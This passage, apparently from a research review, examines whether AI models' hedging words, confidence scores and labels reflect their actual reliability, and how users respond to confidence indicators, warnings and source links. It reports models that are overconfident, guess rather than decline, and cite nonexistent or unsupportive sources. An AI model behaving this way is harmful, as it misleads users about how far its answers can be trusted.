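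The 0.70 is less impressive than it looks, because a model that marked every answer as 50% certain would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75. Readers could not use that model's wording to tell which answers were more reliable. A higher score can therefore come from hedging more as well as from hedging in the right places.

Faithfulness also differs from accuracy. Yona and colleagues defend it as a goal because a model can report its own confidence even when it cannot tell which of its claims are true. They imagine a model that has absorbed conspiracy theories and firmly believes one of them. If it hedged that claim, it would misrepresent its own confidence. Stating the claim firmly would be honest, but the user would still get a confident falsehood. Faithful hedges can warn readers of an error only when the model's confidence is low, and estimating confidence by repeated sampling misses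 any mistake the model makes every time.

### Whether a phrase keeps its meaning

A model could use hedges differently from people and still be useful. If it always wrote "perhaps" when it was 80% confident, a regular user could learn to read its "perhaps" as 80%. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions to see whether each model's hedges had a consistent meaning, even if people use those hedges differently.

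The researchers told the models to use at most one hedging phrase per sentence when uncertain. For each phrase, they averaged the model's confidence, again measured by repeated sampling, over all the sentences that contained it. If "I think" appeared in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, its value for that model and task would be 0.7. They averaged confidence over the sentences without a hedge in the same way. They then used seven measures to describe these values.

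| What Liu and Cohan measured | Range across the 13 models |
|---|---|
| Average error when a phrase's value predicts confidence on new questions from the same task | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| The same error on a different task | 0.12 to 0.29 |
| How much one phrase's value varies between tasks (standard deviation divided by average) | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| How much different phrases' values vary within one task (same calculation) | 0.08 to 0.29 |
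| Agreement between tasks on the order of the phrases (correlation) | 0.32 to 0.90 |
| Correlation across tasks between a phrase's value and the model's accuracy | 0.07 to 0.70 |
| Correlation across tasks between a phrase's value and the faithfulness of the model's wording | −0.66 to 0.68 |

A phrase such as "likely" is a fairly steady guide to a model's confidence within one kind of task, but much less so across tasks. In 12 of the 13 models, the confidence behind the same phrase varied more between tasks than the confidence behind different phrases did within a task. A user who learned what "likely" meant in an assistant's history answers could be badly misled by the same word in a medical answer.

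The order of the phrases looks more dependable, since the correlation between tasks was at least 0.68 for 11 of the models. But most of that agreement comes from sentences with no hedge, which tend to rank at the top. When Liu and Cohan left these out, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, though one small Qwen model kept its order. So for most of the models they report, the presence of a hedge matters more than its wording.

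The values of larger models' phrases tended to be steadier across tasks, partly because they differed less from phrase to phrase. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest variation both between tasks (0.11) and between phrases (0.08). A phrase with a stable value is still useless if every other phrase has nearly the same value.

Wrong answers tended to use phrases with lower values than right answers did. For most models, the same phrase also had a higher value on tasks where the model was more accurate, so an answer with a given hedge is generally safer to trust on an easy subject than on a hard one.

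### What models take "likely" to mean

In a 2026 paper in *npj Complexity*, Zhisheng Tang, Ke Shen and Mayank Kejriwal asked models directly what probability words mean. They had several models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama models, assign numbers to 17 such phrases in dozens of short scenarios, and compared those numbers with how people interpret the phrases. Ballon describes the study in *When "Probably" Isn't Enough* for the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute.

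The models differed significantly from people on 13 of the 17 phrases. The gap was widest in the middle of the scale. People take "likely" to mean a probability of about two thirds, while GPT-4 often put it near four fifths. Models and people agreed closely on extremes such as "almost certain". GPT-3.5 matched people better than the newer GPT-4 did on several phrases. One of the researchers writes in AIhub's *“Probably” doesn’t mean the same thing to your AI* (2026) that models and people also diverged sharply on "maybe".

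Small changes in the sentence mattered too. Replacing "they" with "he" or "she" made the models give some phrases nearly the same number in every scenario. The researchers suspect that sentences about a man or a woman are more formulaic in the training data.

If GPT-4 wrote "likely" only when it was 80% confident, readers who took the word to mean 67% would trust it slightly too little. But when asked what probability a word means, a model may give a number that doesn't match how it uses the word in its own answers. Duan and colleagues studied how models use hedging phrases by giving them a list of phrases and some worked examples, having them answer questions step by step, and checking which phrases accompanied right answers.

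They first scored each answer by what its phrases mean to people, using a table of 115 phrases that they compiled from earlier research. If an answer contained several phrases, they averaged the scores. The AUC was above 0.5 in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, so the phrases' ordinary meanings carry some information about whether an AI's answer is right. With GPT-4o on school science questions, these scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than two standard measures based on the model's probabilities and repeated samples.

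The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where answers that sounded more confident to a human reader were somewhat more likely to be wrong (AUC 0.41).

Duan and colleagues then ignored how people interpret each phrase and instead fitted the phrase scores that best predicted correctness. This raised the mathematics figure to around 0.6. The table compares the fitted scores for GPT-4o on science questions with people's interpretations of the phrases.

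| Phrase | People's reading | Fitted score for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |

The scores in the last column run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, which suggests that the researchers rescaled them, so they do not mean that every "likely" answer was wrong. Many phrases were also probably rare in the 300 training questions per set. The order of the phrases is more informative than the scores. From GPT-4o, "I think" was a better sign of a correct answer than "very likely", which few readers would guess.

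Scores fitted to one model also worked reasonably well on others, with AUCs of 0.60 to 0.72 on the science questions. Models therefore seem to share some patterns of wording, and experience with one assistant may help users a little in judging another. But all the models in this study are now old.

### Why some results look better than others

Some studies report that models express their confidence very well, while others report that they hardly express it at all. These studies often use the same name for different measurements.

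Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight tasks. They compared each model's token probabilities with its "linguistic confidence", a score from 0 to 10 that the model gives its own answer. On individual questions, the correlation between the two averaged only 0.135. Because linguistic confidence here is a numerical score, the study does not cover phrases such as "possibly".

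One reason is that many models gave nearly every answer an 8, a 9 or a 10, and scores that vary so little cannot track anything closely. The scores may still predict errors despite their low correlation with token probabilities, because those probabilities are imperfect predictors too. In a small additional test, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 nano each question 16 times and combined the answers by vote. A simple majority was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting "very confident" answers more than "uncertain" ones raised this to 75.3%, and weighting by the 0 to 10 score raised it to 78.3%, so the model's words held some information about which answers were right, and the finer scale held more.

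Two studies of confidence stated as a number are more encouraging. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found that two models' stated confidence separated right from wrong answers to trivia questions with AUCs of 0.956 and 0.937. That is far better than readers achieve from ordinary wording, but the test had only 100 questions, and the models got nine and eight of them wrong. Asking about the same answers again in equivalent words changed the stated confidence by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) reports that higher stated confidence generally goes with higher accuracy in newer models too, but that all eight models it tested on one hard set of questions were overconfident. The gap between average confidence and accuracy ranged from 10 points for the best model, Claude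 Sonnet 5, to 60 points for the worst.

The subject also matters, but not consistently. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' uncertainty estimates were better on reasoning tasks than on knowledge questions. In Duan's results for GPT-4o, by contrast, hedges worked on science facts but failed on mathematics. The form of the answer may matter more than the subject. Meyer and colleagues got their excellent results with short trivia answers. In their test of confidence labels on 100 claims in biographies, the labels differed only modestly between claims that the evidence supported and claims it contradicted.

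Instruction tuning, the training stage that turns a program that continues text into an assistant that follows requests, also changes how models report confidence. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, tuned models had a calibration error of 0.287, against 0.191 for the untuned versions. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) similarly found that instruction tuning raised models' confidence more than it improved their accuracy. In Zhang's study, praise, criticism and even irrelevant remarks before a question also raised the models' confidence scores, which then followed the token probabilities less closely.

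The prompt probably affects hedging more than any of these factors. The models Yona tested never hedged by default, while the results of Duan and of Liu and Cohan came from prompts that asked for hedges. Most users don't ask for hedges, so everyday answers may express much less of a model's uncertainty than answers to those prompts.

### Guessing and declining to answer

The clearest warning an assistant can give is to decline to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Users then don't have to rely on their own sense of how much doubt a phrase expresses, and they have no wrong answer to accept. Declining also suits the one distinction that models seem to make fairly consistently, between having a reservation and having none.

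Many tests of AI models count only right answers, which rewards guessing over saying "I don't know". Suppose instead that a test gives 1 point for a right answer, takes away k points for a wrong one and gives 0 for "I don't know". A model with a probability p of being right can expect p − k(1 − p) points from answering, so it should answer only if p is above k/(k + 1). With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold is 75%. With no penalty, even a wild guess raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues (2026) argue that tests that count only right answers encourage hallucinations.

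The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess in this sense with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and is the share of those on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 figures are for the models' maximum effort setting.

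The differences between leading models are very large, which shows that frequent guessing is avoidable. But the rate leaves out how many questions a model gets right, so it does not measure how often its answers are wrong. The table compares two invented models that each face 100 questions.

| | Knowledgeable model that guesses | Less knowledgeable model that declines |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 30 |
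| Questions not answered correctly | 20 | 70 |
| "Hallucination rate" | 60% | 11% |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 8 |
| Questions declined | 8 | 62 |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 13% | 21% |

The second model guesses far less readily, but its answers are more likely to be wrong. The rate also ignores the correct answers lost when a model declines. A model gets credit for declining even when it would have answered correctly, so one that answered nothing would score a perfect 0%. A model that withholds its doubtful answers may also withhold many correct ones.

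The rate also doesn't reflect how a wrong answer was worded. "Possibly Dar es Salaam" would presumably count as a guess just as "Dar es Salaam" does, although the first gives the reader some warning. To compare assistants, a user would need to know the firm's rate, the accuracy, the share of given answers that are wrong, and the number of right answers withheld.

A model needs a good estimate of its chance of being right in order to decline at the right moments. In a test by Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, models could decline to answer, and the confidence they reported was more closely related to how committed they were to an answer than to whether it was right. Telling models to express uncertainty can also make them decline more often. In Yona and colleagues' experiments, this instruction raised the share of unanswered questions from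 1% to 10%.

### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

Developers can also train a model to hedge, though training on people's ratings tends to discourage it because raters mark down uncertain answers. Eikema and colleagues avoid ratings altogether. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, uses the model's own disagreements as teaching material and needs no list of correct answers. It creates training examples in five steps:

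1. The model answers a question, choosing words at random according to its own probabilities.
2. The researchers split the answer into separate claims. (They skipped this in their experiments, because nearly all the answers made only one.)
3. They estimate the model's confidence in each claim from how many of its other answers to the question contradict it.
4. They add the phrase that matches this confidence, from "impossible" through "possible" and "likely" to "certain".
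5. They join the hedged claims into a new answer.

The researchers repeated this ten times for each of 5,654 questions. Suppose eight of the ten answers to a question name one film director and the other two each name someone different. Each answer is compared with the other nine. An answer naming the popular choice conflicts with two of them, so its confidence is 7/9, or 0.78, which is expressed as "quite likely". Each of the other two answers conflicts with all nine, so its confidence is 0, which is expressed as "impossible". The researchers then trained the model to imitate the whole collection, so that it can hedge in a single reply without repeated sampling.

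In one version, called "interweave", another language model worked the phrase into the sentence. In the other, "postfix", the researchers added a short sentence such as "It is likely" at the end. The table shows Yona's banded faithfulness score for three small open models on questions about films, books and people.

| | Tülu 3 (8B) | OLMo 2 (7B) | OLMo 2 (13B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
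| Before training, with a request to hedge | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Trained, phrase added at the end | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Trained, phrase worked into the sentence | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The largest model did almost as well on two other sets of questions, with scores of 0.76 and 0.77. Its answers changed little apart from the hedges, and accuracy on the three sets fell by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the set and the version. A different list of phrases worked equally well (0.80), so the method doesn't depend on the exact words.

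These scores need the same caution as Yona's, because a model that called every answer 50% certain would score 0.75. But the trained models did not do this, and the 13B model used the full range of phrases. If the same mix of phrases had been assigned to its answers at random, it would have scored only about 0.63 (counting each phrase as the midpoint of its confidence band). The rise to 0.78 therefore reflects a better match between phrases and answers.

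The model's wording could be very strange, however. One answer was "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us", which offers a name while casting doubt on it. More than half of the model's answers to the main set of questions included "impossible" or "almost impossible". Such doubt was reasonable, since it got only about 22% of these questions right, but "I don't know" would have been clearer.

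When the trained model went wrong, it often did so by sounding too sure. It used "very likely" in 7.5% of all its answers, but in 27% of those that had become less faithful than before training.

The study also leaves open how much the training would help users. Eikema and colleagues measured whether the wording matched the model's consistency, but did not report how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. They acknowledge that a trained model can still be confidently wrong. The answers were short, and it would be harder to hedge a long reply with dozens of claims and keep it readable.

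### Training for the listener

LACIE, a 2024 training method by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, instead trains models to use wording that leads a listener to the right decision, regardless of how consistent the model's answers are. Unlike Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, it needs questions with known answers. But it can discourage confident wording even on a mistake the model makes every time, if training on other questions has taught the model that such answers are risky. There is also better evidence that LACIE works with people, since it did well in a small test with human judges.

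The weak point is that the listener during training was another language model. If language models interpret "likely" as 80% and people interpret it as 67%, a model could learn hedges that suit language models rather than people. The human test suggests that this did not undermine the result, but with five judges it could not detect small differences in how people read individual phrases.

Band, Li and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to longer texts in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. A simulated reader uses a passage to answer related questions, giving a probability for each answer, and the model receives a higher reward when those probabilities are well calibrated. The trained model writes phrases such as "I am certain that" or gives a percentage for individual claims. In tests, both people and simulated readers gave better calibrated answers when using its texts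 than when using texts from models trained only to be factual. This reward is closer to what users need than faithfulness is, because it depends on what a reader concludes and whether that is right.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask their models, in published guidelines, to express uncertainty. The first version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Whether an answer will be right is uncertain in advance, so the ranking alone doesn't determine when a model should hedge and when it should decline, which depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before.

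Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says that Claude should have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, admit when it doesn't know something, and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. These requirements combine Yona's faithfulness with calibration, and the two can conflict when a model has high confidence in something false.

Neither document assigns probabilities to words such as "likely" and "possibly", as the climate panel's scale does.

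## Confidence labels, percentages and sources compared with wording

An assistant's interface can also show doubt separately from the answer's wording, by putting "low confidence" or a percentage below the text, marking doubtful passages in colour, or linking to sources. A percentage may be less ambiguous than "likely", but readers still have to know what it is a percentage of.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews, a survey and an experiment on how ordinary users understand such signals. Four of the six authors did the work at Meta, which has its own chatbot. The team collected the data between March and June 2025.

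### What people think "confidence" means

The researchers interviewed eight AI users in the United States, aged 16 to 29, and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine. All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they had conflicting ideas of what its confidence meant:

- Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right.
- Others took it to be the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source.
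- One took high confidence as a sign that the AI had already checked the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

Several people switched between these meanings during the interview, and the meaning a reader has in mind can affect whether they check an answer. If a ten-sentence answer is labeled "85% confident", a reader using the second meaning expects one or two false sentences and may look for them, while a reader using the third checks nothing.

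Most of the eight young participants preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact, but some objected that a number is vague without an explanation of how the AI arrived at it. Such a small, young sample can't show how common these views are.

The survey covered 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. About 95% felt at least somewhat confident that they could judge the accuracy of a chatbot's answers, and 45% felt quite or extremely confident. Many of them probably overrate themselves, since readers in experiments are poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. This confidence may also make people less attentive. Some participants in *Trust Me on This* overlooked explanations when they felt sure of their own knowledge.

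In the survey, 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice. Yet asking the chatbot how confident it was was among the least common ways of checking an answer, along with comparing several chatbots. People more often searched the web or looked at the AI's sources. Only 14 of the 1,000 respondents said they always checked, and 39 said they never did.

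### Labels on right and wrong answers

In the experiment, each of 5,151 people saw a screenshot of one question and one answer. The question was how to care for a snake plant, how fast a pushed block accelerates, or what dose of the blood-pressure drug labetalol doctors recommend. Some saw a correct answer. Others saw a wrong one that recommended watering the plant every day, multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, or gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

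The chatbot's answer came with no indicator or with one of five: a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a label in a speech bubble, source icons, or source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree". High and low confidence both appeared on right and wrong answers. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether its answer was right, and rated it again.

The table shows the size of the differences in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

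| Difference | Before people knew if the answer was right | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, right answers compared with wrong ones | 0.08 | 1.94 |
| Trust, largest significant gap between two indicators | 0.16 | none |
| Overall impression, right answers compared with wrong ones | 0.12 | 2.40 |
| Overall impression, largest significant gap between two indicators | 0.20 | none |

The type of indicator made no detectable difference once people knew whether the answer was right. Users at home often never find out, so the first column is closer to their situation. In that column, people trusted source icons and plain confidence labels slightly more than percentages, even though most interviewees had said they preferred percentages.

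Before the reveal, people also rated how accurate the answer seemed. Right answers averaged 3.78 out of 5 and wrong ones 3.63, a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. That equals an AUC of about 0.55 if the ratings follow bell curves.

There is no sign that any of the confidence indicators made users better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Users gave answers marked as high-confidence an average accuracy rating of 3.77, compared with 3.62 for those marked as low-confidence, and this effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

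The indicators could hardly have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, because the displayed confidence was unrelated to correctness. If every right answer had carried high confidence and every wrong one low confidence, the two effects together would have separated the ratings by about 0.3 points, for an AUC of about 0.59, so even perfectly placed indicators would have helped little. Steyvers and colleagues got AUCs of 0.65 to 0.69 by matching wording to a model's imperfect confidence, which suggests that this study's setting weakened the indicators. Each person saw a single screenshot, had no other answer to compare it with, and gained nothing by judging well. Nobody could open the sources, so the study could test only whether the appearance of evidence reassures people.

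Warren and colleagues recommend cautious indicators because confident errors seem to damage trust most. After the reveal, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. But high confidence tended to raise people's first ratings, so their trust may have fallen more only because it started higher.

### Sources that people can open

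Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of adding working links to an AI's answers. In the study, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They saw answers from an AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

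The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to seem more plausible than its right ones. This is why the first AUC in the table is below 0.5.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.44 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.48 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.53 |
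| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.51 |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources alone cut acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and did not reduce acceptance of right ones. This difference in effect was significant (p = 0.002), so sources did help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but people still did only slightly better than guessing.

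Leaving out the explanation helps people reject wrong answers but also makes them reject more right ones. At the rates in the table, sources alone lead to more correct decisions than sources with an explanation only if more than about 43% of the AI's answers are wrong. With an assistant that is usually right, giving both would be better.

Much of the benefit probably came from opening the links, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When people opened a source, they accepted 63% of the wrong answers, compared with 76% when they had sources but left them closed. They also took longer, 2.1 minutes per question instead of 1.1. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the difference may come from more careful people clicking more. The sources were real, relevant and generally accurate, but people still accepted most of the wrong answers after opening one.

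AI assistants sometimes cite pages that do not exist or do not support the claim. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI search results to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Adding references raised trust, regardless of whether the links were valid, broken or invented. A link is therefore a poor cue to reliability, and readers who don't open it may be worse off than if they had seen no link, because it can falsely reassure them.

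Asking the assistant follow-up questions is a weak substitute for opening a source. In a preparatory study, Kim and colleagues had 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT and then try follow-up prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". People changed their answers in only 3 of 47 cases but became more confident in 19 of them.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, compared with none of the 12 for right answers. One contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half.

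People accepted 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations were contradictory and 83% of those whose explanations were consistent (p = 0.002). A contradiction was an excellent sign of error in this small set, but three quarters of the wrong explanations had none. The comparison rests on only three questions. Kim and colleagues did not add the contradictions themselves, so the answers that had them may have been easier to reject for other reasons.

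They suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. This would help readers who miss a contradiction, but not those who notice it and still trust the answer.

### One warning for every answer

The simplest label is a standing notice that the AI can be wrong. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested one modelled on ChatGPT's September 2023 notice: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Each of the 419 participants rated 18 answers, and about half of the participants saw the warning with every answer.

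GPT-3.5 wrote a true answer to each question and, on request, a mildly false one and a wildly false one. When the question was what colour the sun looks from space, the answers were white, pale violet and neon green. The table gives the average accuracy ratings out of 5.

| Answer | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Mildly false | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Wildly false | 2.56 | 2.30 |

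The warning lowered ratings of false answers and left those of true ones unchanged. This is surprising because the same notice appeared on every answer, so it didn't show which ones were false. It probably made people think harder about what they already knew, much as a randomly placed hedge can prompt a search. That works when a falsehood is easy to doubt, but even with the warning, participants recognised only 32% of the mildly false answers as false, up from 25%. A current assistant's honest errors are likely to be more like these than like the neon green sun example.

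Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, also found some benefit. They had 400 people answer difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a photographed jar. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it. On the logic questions, this group followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice than people who saw no reminder. On the jar questions, the reminder did not help people choose which advice to follow, perhaps because they could not verify the count from a photograph.

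The reminder did not significantly raise the accuracy of people's final answers on either task. Both experiments were short, and Bo and colleagues expect a fixed notice to lose its effect as users get used to it.

### Marking the doubtful passages

If a long answer contains one false date among thirty correct facts, a single label for the whole answer does not show users which fact to check. Highlighting parts of the answer can show them where to look, but its effects depend on what is highlighted.

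Bo and colleagues marked GPT-4o's low-probability words in pink and red for another group. On the logic questions, this group followed less of the wrong advice and somewhat less of the right advice, though the latter drop could be due to chance. Li and Aral found that highlighting uncertain text lowered trust but also made people spend less time on the search results. Their abstract reports lower trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low, but the study didn't test green marks, for high confidence, on their own. Participants saw either orange marks, for low confidence, or a mixture of orange and green.

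Colours can also alert people to errors they had missed. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), people who had first rated a flawed answer as accurate trusted the model less once coloured scores marked its mistakes. But the researchers wrote the scores by hand, so no system had to find the mistakes. Highlights can also mark supporting evidence instead of doubt. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models highlight the facts from the question that they used in their answers. This helped people recognise right answers but made wrong ones more convincing.

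Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, built a system that marks doubtful passages and also helps readers check them. It works in four steps:

1. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, writes a long answer, and the system records signals from the writing process.
2. The system picks out words, sentences and longer passages that might be wrong, as well as statements that seem to conflict with each other.
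3. A statistical model uses the signals to estimate the chance that the facts support each word, sentence or passage. A claim with a 30% chance gets a priority score of 0.7. To train and test this model, the researchers used 7,059 examples that GPT-5.4 had labelled with the help of web searches.
4. A side panel lists the highest-priority items first. Clicking on one opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests a way to check it.

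Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 tried U-Lens. They imagined preparing background material for a teammate and could make five checks on each of two long answers. For one answer they used U-Lens, and for the other they saw a label of low, medium or high support on each sentence.

| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks wasted on correct text (of five) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
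| Correct verdicts after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The first two differences were statistically significant, but the third could be due to chance. U-Lens helped people choose what to check, but it is unclear whether it helped them decide if what they checked was true.

The sentence labels came from the same statistical model, so much of the gain probably came from pointing to smaller pieces of text, ranking them and explaining the concern. But no group read unmarked answers, so the experiment does not show how much either display improves on plain text. The researchers also left out answers with hardly any errors. If a stronger assistant made one mistake in a long answer, most of the items at the top of the list would be correct, and more of the readers' checks would find no error.

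Marking some passages also changes how people read the rest. Six participants worried that U-Lens fragmented their reading or narrowed their attention, and one said they would never check an error in a sentence it had left unmarked. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents another way to score passages, warns that readers may assume somebody has checked the unmarked text, which can still contain errors the model repeats every time. Readers who think high confidence means "already checked" would be especially easy to mislead.

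### Which option helps most?

The table compares the options using the experiments above. Arrows show the change when researchers added each feature, except for contradictions, where the arrows compare consistent explanations with contradictory ones.

| Option | Information beyond the wording | Effort for the reader | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence label or percentage | The model's estimate for this answer, if the estimate is good | A glance, but people disagree about the meaning | Low confidence makes them slightly less believable | Low confidence makes right answers less believable too |
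| General warning | None about this answer | A glance, plus any check it prompts | Fewer on logic questions, no clear change on estimates | Fewer on logic questions, no clear change on estimates |
| Links to sources | Outside evidence, if the links are real and relevant | About a minute more per question when people open them | 78% → 68% without an explanation, 83% → 77% with one | 33% → 27% without an explanation, 22% → 20% with one |
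| Contradiction in the explanation | None, but it proves that at least one statement is false | Close reading | 83% → 70% | Unknown, since no right answer had one |
| Marked passages | Where in the answer the doubt lies | 22 minutes for five checks and notes with U-Lens | Fewer on logic questions | Possibly more |

Working links have the best results, because they reduced acceptance of wrong answers without making people reject more right ones. They are also the only option in the table that gives readers evidence from outside the model, so they can expose even errors made with full confidence. But people don't know when to use them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants opened sources for about 27% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones.

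A good confidence label could help readers decide which answers to check. One of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted confidence indicators to show "how much research I should put in myself". If a label appeared mainly on wrong answers, readers could spend their few clicks checking those answers, even if the label barely changed what they believed at first. None of these experiments tested such a label alongside sources that readers could click. The closest version had both sources and confidence wording, but the wording was unrelated to correctness and the sources were pictures.
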